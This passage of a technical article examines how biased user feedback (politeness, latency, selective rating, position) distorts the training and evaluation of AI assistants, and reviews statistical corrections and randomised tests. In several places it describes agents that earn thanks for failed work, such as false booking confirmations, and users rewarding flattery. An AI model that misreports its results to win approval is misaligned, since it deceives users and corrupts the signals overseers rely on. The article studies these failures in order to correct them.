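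Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The 0.6-billion-parameter model handled 30 shopping requests a day. Kongsilp tested it on separate requests and scored how well its purchases matched them, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared five ways of choosing what the model learned from, with five runs of each, though one run crashed.

| How the nightly lessons were chosen | Average score on day 14 |
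|---|---|
| By the true outcome | 63 |
| By the user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| By the model's own judgement | 27 |
| By the model's own judgement, after hearing the user | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved at first, to averages of 55 and 45 on day 7, and then declined. In a separate year-long experiment, the version that also received the user's feedback finished with an average of 5, while a run trained on true outcomes finished at 61. Scores changed mostly because models gained or lost the ability to complete a purchase at all. The runs also differed in more than how they were judged, because every model except the one trained on true outcomes got a second try at failed tasks and was trained on the results.

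Kongsilp then used a separate model to score users' reactions. Its input did not include the shopping model's actions, and it did not change during a run, so the shopping model could not influence its standards. With users who reacted as people often do, one version of the scoring model treated politeness as approval. After the shopping model had failed to buy any shoes, one user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The scoring model gave this its top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, dropped to a score of 3 or less, and never recovered.

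A user's politeness can give the assistant credit that its response did not earn. Kongsilp's next reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and discarded the reaction if not. Among recorded reactions in which users politely complained or gave up, the new reader classified 1 per cent as successes, compared with 15.8 per cent for the previous one. This test favours the new reader, which Kongsilp designed after seeing the old one fail on the same kind of user.

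With the new reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning on the first night from a single response that politely gave up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for models that learned from true outcomes, but Kongsilp did not establish whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

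Across 97 two-week runs, models that learned from a larger share of failures had lower final scores (correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all runs began at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven had final scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13 runs, only one finished below 28, and its model never learned anything.

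A final experiment used τ²-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk. Like the traveller in the booking simulation, its customers could not see whether the agent had actually changed their booking or order, so they thanked it for failed work even though no one had trained it to hide anything. The reader correctly understood customers who said they were satisfied, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate on all test tasks fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days.

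Not all of the decline was due to mistaken thanks, because the larger model also fell from 23 to 13 per cent when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes concerned airlines, and the model got worse at other tasks. With three runs of each kind, the overall difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on airline tasks, where the models that learned from true successes finished at 35 per cent and those that learned from customers' reactions averaged 2 per cent.

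Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, since people don't do these things out of politeness. Such actions can reveal a failure that the customer could not see at first. But a customer may also cancel a good booking because they fell ill.

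## Statistical corrections for biased feedback logs

A company that has only a log of ratings can try to correct it in three broad ways. It can subtract the part of a rating that an outside cause explains, give more weight to kinds of ratings that are underrepresented in the log, or treat the user's real opinion as a hidden variable and infer it. Researchers developed most of these methods for film ratings and search engines, and have recently adapted some of them to reward models.

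### Terms for the user, the item and the day

In 2006, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings and offered a prize for predicting others. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, built models around a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + user term + film term + match between user and film

If the average rating is 3.6 stars, a film usually gets 0.4 more than average, and a strict user usually gives 0.5 less, the model predicts 3.5 stars before it considers the user's taste. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Koren let the film and user terms change over time and gave each user a separate term for every day on which they rated films. A day term can absorb the effect of a bad mood or of a relative using the same account. On the Netflix data, the time-dependent terms cut the typical error from 0.980 to 0.960 stars in a model that didn't match films to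 users' tastes. Day terms can't predict a user's mood on future days, but they keep one bad day from distorting the estimate of the user's lasting taste.

An assistant's developer could likewise add terms for the user and the hour. This needs several ratings from each user, but most users give few or none. If a user has rated only one response, the user term can fit that rating exactly, so the rating contributes nothing to the estimate of the response. Modellers avoid this by shrinking the terms towards zero, but the terms then remove less of the effect of the user's mood.

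Hour terms also fail when a company switches everyone to a new version at once. If the switch happens at noon, the afternoon terms absorb the new version's quality along with the server load. The terms can separate quality from load only if both versions run during the same hours. User terms assume that a strict user takes the same amount off every response. Subtracting a medical expert's average rating would therefore remove the effect of the expert's strictness but not of the expert's liking for jargon.

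### Rewards that the system cannot affect

Koren's terms describe who rated and when. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) instead separates the part of a reward that a learning system can affect from the part it can't. One example is a controller for a mobile phone network, which gets a higher reward when fewer customers suffer from low bandwidth. News events, traffic accidents and the weather change how many customers do, whatever the controller does.

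They divide the state of the world into x and e. The part x is *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value:

P(next x, next e | x, e, action) = P(next x | x) × P(next e | x, e, next x, action)

They then assume that the reward is a sum:

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, action)

The total future reward splits into two sums in the same way, and the policy affects only the second. Any policy that maximizes the second sum therefore maximizes the total. For an assistant, x might be the server load, and r_exo might be the irritation that load causes regardless of the answer.

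Subtracting r_exo leaves the best policy unchanged, so the benefit lies in learning that policy from fewer trials. Dietterich and colleagues prove that their bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy falls when

variance of the exogenous part > −2 × its covariance with the rest

If the exogenous part is unrelated to the rest, their covariance is zero and subtracting it always lowers the variance. Subtracting it can raise the variance if the two move in opposite directions. Suppose busy hours annoy users but also make a useful answer more valuable to them. If the exogenous part has a variance of 1, the rest has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1, the total variance is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. Subtracting the exogenous part raises it to 4.

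When the exogenous variables are unknown, the paper's algorithms search for the largest part of the state whose next value, given its current value, is almost independent of the action and the rest of the state. In experiments, separating out this part sped up learning considerably on some problems but not on others.

Server load is exogenous to a single response, but perhaps not to a whole product, because a model that writes long answers to millions of people lengthens the queue for all of them. A user's mood stops being exogenous after the first turn, since the assistant's earlier answers affect it. Even an exogenous event can change which action earns the most reward. In the failed booking, the false confirmation still has a higher r_end than the honest report after subtracting the average loss caused by the tool's failure.

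### Which seconds to subtract

The same distinction determines how much of a measured delay's effect to remove. Suppose each second of waiting lowers an assistant's thumbs-up rate by one percentage point. Version B writes longer answers than version A and happened to run mostly at busy hours.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the queue | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Average time to write the answer | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
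| Thumbs-up | 70% | 60% |

B trails by 10 points in the log. B ran at busy hours, so its users waited 6 seconds longer in the queue. This extra queue time is a confounder, and removing its effect reduces B's deficit to 4 points, which is the right comparison for the present system. B's users waited another 10 seconds because its answers are longer and take more time to generate, which makes those seconds a mediator. Removing the effect of all 16 extra seconds makes B appear to lead by 6 points, but that lead would be real only on hardware that generated answers instantly.

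The effect of each second of waiting on ratings differs between products, so a developer has to estimate it, for example by comparing ratings of the same version after short and long queues. This works if people who use the assistant at busy hours are otherwise similar to other users, which the Copilot data give some reason to doubt. If the developer switches to a smaller model whenever the queue passes a certain length, the two models never run at the same queue length, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the wait using the log.

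*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which subtraction removes a reward model's bias toward longer answers. A hidden variable, user engagement, makes answers both better and longer, while users' preferences depend only on the content. The reward model receives a noisy measure of the content but the exact length, so it gives length some of the weight that belongs to content. A policy could then raise its reward by padding its answers. The correction predicts both the preference and the content measure from length, subtracts those predictions, and then relates the two remainders to each other. Across 100 runs, it gave length a weight of about zero.

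That was the right answer because the simulation was designed so that length had no effect on preference. Real users may value detail, which requires longer responses, and the correction would then remove part of what they value.

### Clicks at the top of the page

Subtraction adjusts the value of a rating. Reweighting leaves the value alone and changes how much each rating counts. Search engines are the classic case, because people click on the first result partly because they see it first, a tendency known as *position bias*. Thorsten Joachims and colleagues proposed the standard correction in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016). As *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains their model, a user examines the result at rank i with probability p, the propensity, and clicks on it if it is relevant:

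P(click) = p(rank) × P(relevant)

*Inverse propensity scoring* weights each click by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that the user examined the result. If users always examine the first result and examine the tenth 40 per cent of the time, a click on the tenth should count as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 clicks. As *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) describes, a model trained this way converges to the one that true relevance labels would have produced, given enough clicks and correct propensities. The method doesn't need the same query to occur twice, which would also matter for assistants because users seldom repeat each other's prompts.

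*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) gives weights for clicks on a real search engine, which rise from 1 at the first rank to 1.89 at the fifth and 2.51 at the tenth. The weights come from the ratio of clicks at different ranks. This ratio reflects relevance as well as attention, because a search engine puts its best results at the top. Real clicks also include invalid ones and deliberate attacks, which can distort the propensities a model learns from them.

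A search engine can separate attention from relevance by showing the same result at randomly chosen ranks. If a page then gets half as many clicks at rank five as at rank one, the difference must come from the rank. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) avoids this randomization by learning a propensity model and a relevance model together from ordinary clicks. Attention and relevance can be separated this way because rank affects whether people look at a page but not whether the page is relevant.

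Weighting can't correct every distortion of clicks. Users also click on irrelevant results near the top because they trust the search engine, which turns the equation into

P(click) = α(rank) × P(relevant) + β(rank)

The β term is the rate of clicks on irrelevant results. Dividing by a propensity rescales those clicks but doesn't remove them. The correction in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) subtracts β, then divides by α. An assistant with a famous name may have the same problem if some users click thumbs-up on a poor answer because they trust the model.

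### Weighting the users who rate

For an assistant, the propensity that matters most is the probability that a user rates a response at all. Suppose 500 users receive a factual answer and 500 have a friendly chat. Sixty per cent like the factual answer and 80 per cent like the chat, so the true average is 70 per cent. Ten per cent of users rate the factual answer, but only 2 per cent rate the chat.

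| | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Weight | Weighted thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 50 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Friendly chats | 10 | 8 | 50 | 400 |

The raw share of thumbs-up is 38 out of 60, or 63 per cent. After weighting, the share is 700 out of 1,000, which is the correct 70 per cent.

The calculation assumes that, among people who received the same kind of response, those who liked it were as likely to click as those who didn't. If instead 1 per cent of satisfied chat users click and 6 per cent of dissatisfied ones do, the chats produce 4 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down. The click rate for chats is still one in fifty, so the weight is still 50, but the weighted thumbs-up for chats fall to 200 and the overall estimate falls to 50 per cent. The uncorrected share, 34 out of 60 or 57 per cent, is closer to the truth.

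Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues dealt with this problem for recommenders in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). People mostly rate songs they have chosen to hear, so the researchers used a Yahoo dataset in which users had also rated some songs picked at random. They took a small part of the random ratings to estimate the chance of a rating separately for each number of stars. Applied to the chats, the formula is

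P(rates | liked) = P(liked | rated) × P(rates) / P(liked)

Suppose users rate 2 per cent of chats, 40 per cent of those ratings are positive, and a random survey shows that 80 per cent of users liked their chats. The estimated chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating is then 0.4 × 0.02 / 0.8 = 1 per cent. The same calculation gives 6 per cent for dissatisfied users. Weighting the ratings to correct for such differences cut the mean squared error of predictions from 1.89 to 0.99 on the Yahoo songs, but only from 1.20 to 1.09 on a second dataset, of coat ratings. The larger gain depended on having some ratings from people who had not chosen what to rate, and an ordinary log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contains none.

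The other kind of propensity, the chance that a user saw a particular version, can correct for a logged outage. In the earlier example, version A received 90 of the 110 ratings from normal hours but only 10 of the 90 from the outage. Its normal ratings get a weight of 110/90, or about 1.2, and its outage ratings get a weight of 90/10, or 9. Its 54 thumbs-up from normal hours then count as 66, and its 3 from the outage count as 27. The total is 93 out of 200, or 46.5 per cent, which matches the result of averaging over the two conditions.

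A rating with a weight of 9 counts as nine ratings, even if it was a hasty click. At the rating rate of Google's coding assistant, 0.6 per cent, a typical weight would be about 167 (1/0.006). Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. Weighting can't correct for responses that nobody ever rates.

### Doubly robust estimates

Another way to deal with missing ratings is to predict them. *CAB* (2018) calls this the *direct method*: fit a model to the ratings that exist, then use its predictions to fill in the others. The direct method gives a wrong answer if the model is wrong, and inverse propensity scoring gives a wrong answer if the propensities are wrong. A *doubly robust* estimator combines them so that either one can be wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, give the formula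 for a recommender's prediction errors. For an average rating it becomes the mean, over all responses, of

prediction + rated × (rating − prediction) / propensity

Here "rated" is 1 if the response has a rating and 0 if it doesn't. The second part uses the existing ratings to correct the predictions.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 500 factual answers were rated, and 30 of those got a thumbs-up. A model that wrongly predicts a 50 per cent chance of a thumbs-up for each answer gives a total of 250 for all the answers and 25 for the rated ones. The actual count for the rated answers was 30, which is 5 more than predicted. Dividing this difference by the propensity of 0.1 adds 50 to the total, which makes 300 out of 500, the correct 60 per cent. If the model instead correctly predicts 60 per cent but the analyst thinks the propensity is 0.2, the predicted and actual counts for the rated answers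 are both 30. The correction is then zero, so the wrong propensity does not change the estimate.

If both the predicted values and the propensity are wrong, the estimate is 250 + 5/0.2 = 275, or 55 per cent. This is still much better than the 30 per cent that inverse propensity scoring alone gives with the wrong propensity. But *CDR* (2023) warns of "poisonous imputation", in which the predicted values are so far off that filling them in makes the estimate worse. Neither the predictions nor the propensities help if unhappy users are more likely to rate and the analyst doesn't know it, because the model learns from users who chose to rate and the propensities treat those users as typical.

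### Thumbs that point the wrong way

Reweighting treats each rating that exists as correct. But a slow server can turn a user's thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, and politeness can do the reverse. Let μ be the chance that a response the user really liked gets a thumbs-down, and ν the chance that one the user disliked gets a thumbs-up. Then

P(thumbs-up) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(liked) + ν

Suppose 10 per cent of users who like a response rate it thumbs-down (μ) and 20 per cent of those who dislike it rate it thumbs-up (ν). If 62 per cent of ratings are thumbs-up, the true share who liked the response is (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 60 per cent. Developers can apply the same correction when training a reward model. With these rates, the errors cancel on average if each thumbs-up counts as 1.14 thumbs-up minus 0.14 of a thumbs-down, and each thumbs-down as 1.29 thumbs-down minus 0.29 of a thumbs-up.

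To estimate μ and ν without knowing anyone's true opinion, Li and colleagues assume that the data include at least one case that is certain to be liked and one that is certain to be disliked. They consider this assumption easy to satisfy among thousands of ratings. Under it, if the best-rated response gets 90 per cent thumbs-up, the other 10 per cent of ratings must be mistakes. But even the best advice or joke may disappoint one user in ten, and the method would count those users' accurate ratings as errors.

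This version of the correction also uses the same μ and ν for every response. The share of thumbs-up then rises steadily with the share of users who liked the response, so with enough data the uncorrected scores already rank responses correctly, and the correction only fixes their scale. Flips can make the ranking wrong when they are more common for some responses than for others.

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, combines an error correction of this kind with propensity weights for reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. The propensity is the chance that a user gives feedback on a particular response, which varies because people prefer to rate responses they feel strongly about. The weights account for some responses attracting more ratings than others, but don't by themselves account for readers of the same response being more likely to click if they disliked it. The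 paper reports that CausalRM improved results by 49.2 per cent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 per cent on HarmBench, two tests of whether a model behaves safely when users ask for something harmful. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also calls its method CausalRM, but tries to stop reward models from favouring long or agreeable answers.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that when error rates differ between responses, ratings alone generally can't reveal them. Its method needs a small set of labels known to be right, for example from experts. It trains a network to predict μ and ν for each response, uses them to correct the noisy labels, and adjusts the network until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar texts. The reward model then trains with the corrected loss.

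They tested CleanRM on existing datasets by flipping labels, with error rates that varied by response, and keeping 5 per cent of the training labels clean. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true labels that the reward model explains. It is negative when a model does worse than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
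| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The second row supports the argument that a single error rate isn't enough, at least for errors simulated this way. One rival method, SelectiveRM, came close without any clean labels, scoring 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which leaves out a fixed fraction of the data, choosing ratings that disagree with those of similar responses. Leaving out those ratings could be dangerous on a real log. If most travellers happily accept a false booking confirmation and one traveller checks, finds no ticket and complains, SelectiveRM could leave out the complaint because it disagrees with the other ratings.

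Clean labels could also help when users reward flattery, a problem that other corrections don't address. If an expert marks flattering answers as bad, CleanRM can learn that users' thumbs-up on such answers are often wrong. It can't correct ratings that contain no information about whether the answer was good. If the message "Your flight is booked" gets a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time whether or not the ticket exists, then μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.8, so the correction would have to divide by 1 − μ − ν, which is zero. Only the booking tool's records can show which of those messages were true.

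### Copies, and the responses nobody copied

A log of users copying responses contains only positive signals, unlike thumbs ratings, which include thumbs-down. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for such logs. Their equation for observed feedback, Y = Y* × T, divides responses into four groups.

| Group | Liked (Y*) | Inclined to act (T) | Copied (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
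| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A copied response must belong to the first group. One that nobody copied could belong to any of the other three, so ImplicitRM estimates the odds. It uses two small networks on top of the same fixed language model. One predicts q, the chance that the user liked the response, and the other predicts t, the chance that the user was inclined to act. Leaving aside a small constant that keeps the numbers stable, the chance that an uncopied response was liked anyway is

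q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

If q is 0.6 and t is 0.5, this is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43 per cent. For a friendly chat that few people would copy, t might be 0.1, which gives 57 per cent. The missing copy hardly changes the estimate for the chat, as one would want.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Compute q and t for a batch of responses.
2. Use them to work out each response's chance of belonging to each group.
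3. Hold those chances fixed and treat them as labels.
4. Update the first network to predict membership of the two "liked" groups, and the second to predict membership of the two "active" groups.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the same three datasets, which they used to simulate copying. They compared the method with a simple model that treats every uncopied response as disliked and with 14 other methods. The table again gives R².

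| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied means disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best rival | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The two standard corrections did worse than no correction in three of six cases. They were designed for explicit ratings, and applying them here required counting uncopied responses as disliked.

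### What separates liking from copying

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct. It is harder to show that they can be correct, because a log of copies determines only the product q × t. If users copy a response 30 per cent of the time, the log fits equally well whether 60 per cent liked it and half of those were inclined to copy, or 50 per cent liked it and 60 per cent of those were inclined to copy.

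The training loop doesn't choose between them. If the present guesses have the right product, then after one more round the average estimate that users liked the response is

qt + (1 − qt) × q(1 − t) / (1 − qt) = qt + q(1 − t) = q

The estimate doesn't change with the value of q, and the same holds for t. Networks of limited size can't fit every response separately, which may rule out some explanations. But ImplicitRM's two networks have the same structure and receive the same input, so swapping them leaves every predicted copying rate unchanged. The log therefore can't be used to tell which network represents liking and which represents the inclination to copy.

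In search, a result's rank affects how much attention it gets but not its relevance, so rank can be used to separate the two factors. ImplicitRM has no counterpart to rank. Randomly varying the copy button could show, for example, that a larger button raises copying by half, but not how many people who liked a particular response would have copied it. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked their responses would supply that information more directly, if most of them answered.

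Training that compares responses to the same prompt needs no correction if the inclination to copy depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt then has the same t, so the response with the highest copying rate is also the one that the largest share of users liked. The problem remains when two responses to one prompt differ in how easy they are to copy, such as a block of code and a prose explanation.

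ImplicitRM nevertheless did well in the tests, perhaps partly because of how the researchers simulated copying. They converted each dataset's scores into "liked" or "disliked", made action certain for liked responses and 50% likely for disliked ones, and then hid or restored copies at random until a chosen share of the liked responses had one. If the hiding was as random as the description suggests, every liked response had the same chance of a copy. The copying rate would then have been a constant multiple of the true preference, and ranking responses by it would have been right without any correction. The simulation therefore seems to leave out the problem that motivated the method, which is that people copy good factual answers more often than good chats.

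The researchers report that freezing the network for t lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646, and they take this as evidence that the inclination to act varied between responses. In their simulation, it varied between liked and disliked responses, but a disliked response never produces a copy, so the log can't show that variation. R² may have fallen instead because the network was frozen at a poor value.

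R² also falls when a model gets the scale wrong. A reward model that predicts copying rates of 20 and 40 per cent when the true shares are 40 and 80 per cent ranks the responses correctly but still gets a low score. But a better scale can't fully explain ImplicitRM's advantage. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy with GRPO, which compares responses within a group, so a constant factor should have little effect. The share of safe responses on HarmBench rose to 92.6 per cent with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8 per cent for the simple method. The simple method may do worse because it treats thousands of liked responses as disliked, which makes its training data very noisy, and that matters in a finite dataset.

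The labels used as ground truth seem fairly reliable. In the SelectiveRM paper, Pan and colleagues ran a tool that looks for mislabelled data, and it flagged between 1.4 and 6.1 per cent of the examples in these three datasets, compared with 39 per cent in HH-RLHF. A larger worry is that the researchers based the PKU-SafeRLHF labels on how harmful a response was. Their simulated users therefore copied harmless answers and left harmful ones alone, but a real person who wants instructions for something dangerous will copy them. In the real conversations that Liu and colleagues read, some users praised the model for going along with improper requests.

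### Inferring satisfaction from an independence assumption

Interaction-grounded learning, which Tengyang Xie, John Langford and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on a different assumption. The learner never receives a reward, only a reaction such as a gesture or a follow-up message. Xie and colleagues assume that once one knows whether the user was satisfied, the reaction doesn't depend on the prompt or the response:

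P(reaction | satisfied, prompt, response) = P(reaction | satisfied)

The learner trains a policy together with a *decoder*, which classifies reactions as signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It searches for a pair in which the policy produces more apparent satisfaction than a policy known to be bad, such as a random one. This comparison also identifies which reactions indicate satisfaction, since random behaviour rarely produces them. ImplicitRM has no comparable way to identify which of its two networks represents liking.

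In one test, the learner saw a handwritten digit and guessed what it was. It then received a picture of a 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. It learned to recognise the digits without being told what the pictures meant.

Feedback from an assistant's users would often violate the assumption. Satisfied users copy factual answers but not casual conversation, so copying depends on the response even among satisfied users. Mood is less of a problem unless it is related to the response. If a smaller model tends to run on a slower server, the decoder may classify irritation at the server as dissatisfaction with the model's answers. Even a perfect decoder would reward a false booking confirmation, because it satisfies a traveller who believes it.

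### Which correction suits which cause

The table shows how each method handles the main influences on a rating. "If logged" means that the record shows the influence for each rating and that both versions ran with and without it.

| Correction | Latency | Task outcome | Expectation | Mood | Selective rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and time terms | Partly, if load follows the clock | No | Only a user's lasting habits | Partly, with several ratings per user per day | No |
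| Subtracting a measured cause | Queue time, if logged | Only the average effect of an outside failure | If logged | If logged | No |
| Inverse propensity and doubly robust weights | Queue time, if logged | Only if an outside failure was logged and affects all responses alike | If logged | If logged | Yes, if liking a response doesn't affect who rates it |
| Error correction with clean labels, as in CleanRM | Yes, while thumbs still carry information | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No, unless combined with weights |
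| ImplicitRM | No | No | No | No | Only with extra information about who acts |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Only if unrelated to the response | No | Only if unrelated to the response | Only if unrelated to the response | No |

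## Randomised comparisons in live products

The corrections above all need assumptions about things a log may not contain, such as what dissatisfied users would have clicked. A company with a live product can replace many of these assumptions with a coin flip that decides which version of the assistant each user gets. In the earlier notation, the difference between the two versions' average ratings is

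(average q for B − average q for A) + (average h(Z) for B's users − average h(Z) for A's users)

A coin flip doesn't depend on server load, the user's mood or anything else, so the second part is zero apart from chance. This holds even for causes that nobody recorded. In the earlier outage example, version B looked 11 points worse than version A because most of its ratings came from the outage. If the company had run both versions throughout and flipped a coin for each user, about the same share of each version's ratings would have come from the outage. B would then have led by roughly its true 10 points, even if the analyst hadn't known about the outage.

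### What an A/B test compares

*Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) draws on thousands of A/B tests at companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and LinkedIn. Most of these tests involve millions of people. Users keep the same version from one visit to the next, which lets a test measure effects that build up over time, such as growing trust. An assistant's operator could instead choose the version at random for each response. That gives more comparisons per user, but a user who sees both versions may judge one against their memory of the other.

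A randomised comparison measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions. Marissa Mayer, then at Google, described a test in which some users got 30 search results per page instead of 10. According to James Hamilton's *The Cost of Latency*, users had said in a survey that they wanted 30, yet traffic and revenue fell by 20 per cent in the group that got them. Mayer attributed the fall to speed, because the longer page took 0.9 seconds to generate instead of 0.4.

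The random assignment is good evidence that the longer page caused the fall, but not that the delay did, because the groups differed in both speed and number of results. Kohavi and colleagues doubt Mayer's explanation. From tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing that changed only the speed, they calculate that a half-second delay should reduce revenue by about 3 per cent. They suspect the ratio of advertisements to results mattered more. When Bing showed 20 results instead of 10, adding one more advertisement cancelled the loss of revenue, even though it slowed the page further. Cursor's published A/B results are ambiguous in the same way, because its new model was also faster.

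Shared servers can also distort an A/B test. If version B writes long answers and lengthens the queue for everyone, A's users wait longer too, and the comparison understates the delay B causes. The operator can avoid this by giving each group its own servers, in proportion to the group's size.

### Two answers to the same prompt

Random assignment stops differences between users from favouring one version, but those differences still add noise. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, so it usually needs less data.

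The formulas from the first section give a rough estimate of how much less data direct choices require. Thumbs-up rates of 70 and 73 per cent correspond to scores of 0.85 and 0.99. If the same scores determine direct choices, users shown both answers should pick the better version's answer 53.7 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that lead takes about 1,450 choices, compared with about 7,000 thumbs ratings in an A/B test. The difference is larger if some users rate far more generously than others, because generosity affects only the thumbs ratings.

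Search engines use a paired design called *interleaving*. The engine merges the rankings from two systems into one list, in a way that favours neither system if people click at random, and credits each click to the system that supplied the result. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (Chapelle and colleagues, 2012) examined the method with data from two commercial search engines and a search service for scientific papers. In a comparison of five A/B tests with matching interleaving experiments, the A/B tests needed 145 times as much data to reach statistical significance.

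*Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a similar gain in Amazon's shopping search, where a version of interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests across ten live experiments. Its results also correlated highly with those of the A/B tests. This agreement matters because interleaving measures which system people favour when they see results from both, whereas an A/B test measures how people behave when they have only one. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, also from Amazon, covers 75 more experiments.

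Operators can't merge two written answers as easily as two lists, so they ask users to choose between answers shown side by side. The results can differ from those of single ratings. A traveller who sees "Your flight is booked" next to "The booking failed" knows that one of them must be wrong, so the false confirmation loses much of the advantage it has when it appears alone. Flattery may keep its advantage, because a plain answer beside it doesn't expose it as false. Side-by-side choices are also awkward for assistants that take actions, because two versions could each book the same flight.

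### Copilot Arena

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models by having programmers choose between code completions during their everyday work. Its free extension for a popular code editor shows two completions, one above the other, from two of ten models. The programmer can press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift and Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. The models' names appear only after the choice, so reputation can't affect it. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on more than 4.5 million suggestions, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions.

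The software waits until both completions are ready before it shows either, so that a fast model can't win votes by appearing first. The wait therefore depends on the slower model. Users voted less often when the wait was longer, so the researchers began to choose fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Because the wait is the same for both completions, it shouldn't directly affect which one wins. It could still have an indirect effect if patient programmers have different tastes, because they would cast a larger share of the votes on pairs that include a slow model.

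Position had a much larger effect. Users who voted chose the top completion 86 per cent of the time. They took a median of 6 seconds to choose it, which suggests that they weren't pressing Tab automatically. The median for the bottom completion was 9 seconds. The software ordered the models randomly, so neither benefited from position on average.

Even when the order is random, users' habit of choosing the top completion loses information about which model they prefer. Suppose that being on top adds a fixed amount to a completion's score, and that one model would win 60 per cent of choices if position made no difference. With a preference for the top as strong as the one in Copilot Arena, that model wins about 90 per cent of the time when it is on top and 20 per cent when it is below, or 55 per cent overall. This halves its lead, so detecting the lead takes about four times as many votes.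 An analyst can recover part of the lost information by including position in the statistical model, but the ranking in Chi and colleagues' paper leaves position out. This may be one reason why the scores are so close together that the best of the ten models would be expected to beat the worst only about 55 per cent of the time.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

Random order deals with position, but not with length or formatting, which belong to the answers themselves. Public rankings of models can adjust for such features by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

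P(top completion wins) = σ(difference in model scores + γ × difference in style)

The coefficient γ measures how much the feature affects votes, and the model scores then show which model would win if the two answers had the same style. For completion length, Chi and colleagues estimated γ at 0.21 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), so programmers tended to choose longer completions.

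The adjustment, which also accounted for the models' speed, hardly changed the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Flash moved ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, and Llama 3.1 70B moved ahead of GPT-4o, but these models had been within 0.01 points of each other, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. The top three and bottom two kept their places. Rankings could change more in a chat product, where answers vary more in length and formatting than short pieces of code do.

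Because length is a mediator, adjusting for it changes what the ranking measures. The unadjusted ranking shows which model's completions programmers prefer as they are, and the adjusted one shows which they would prefer at equal length.

The mix of tasks affected comparisons between models more than style did. Chi and colleagues compared how often each model beat each of the others on different kinds of work. Of the 90 win rates, 28 were more than 16.6 percentage points higher on website or server code than on algorithm problems, while only 6 were that much higher on Python than on other languages. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each pair of models had few votes on each kind of task. Still, random assignment gives a valid answer only for the people and tasks in the experiment, and the ranking could change if different programmers installed the extension.

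### Adding delay on purpose

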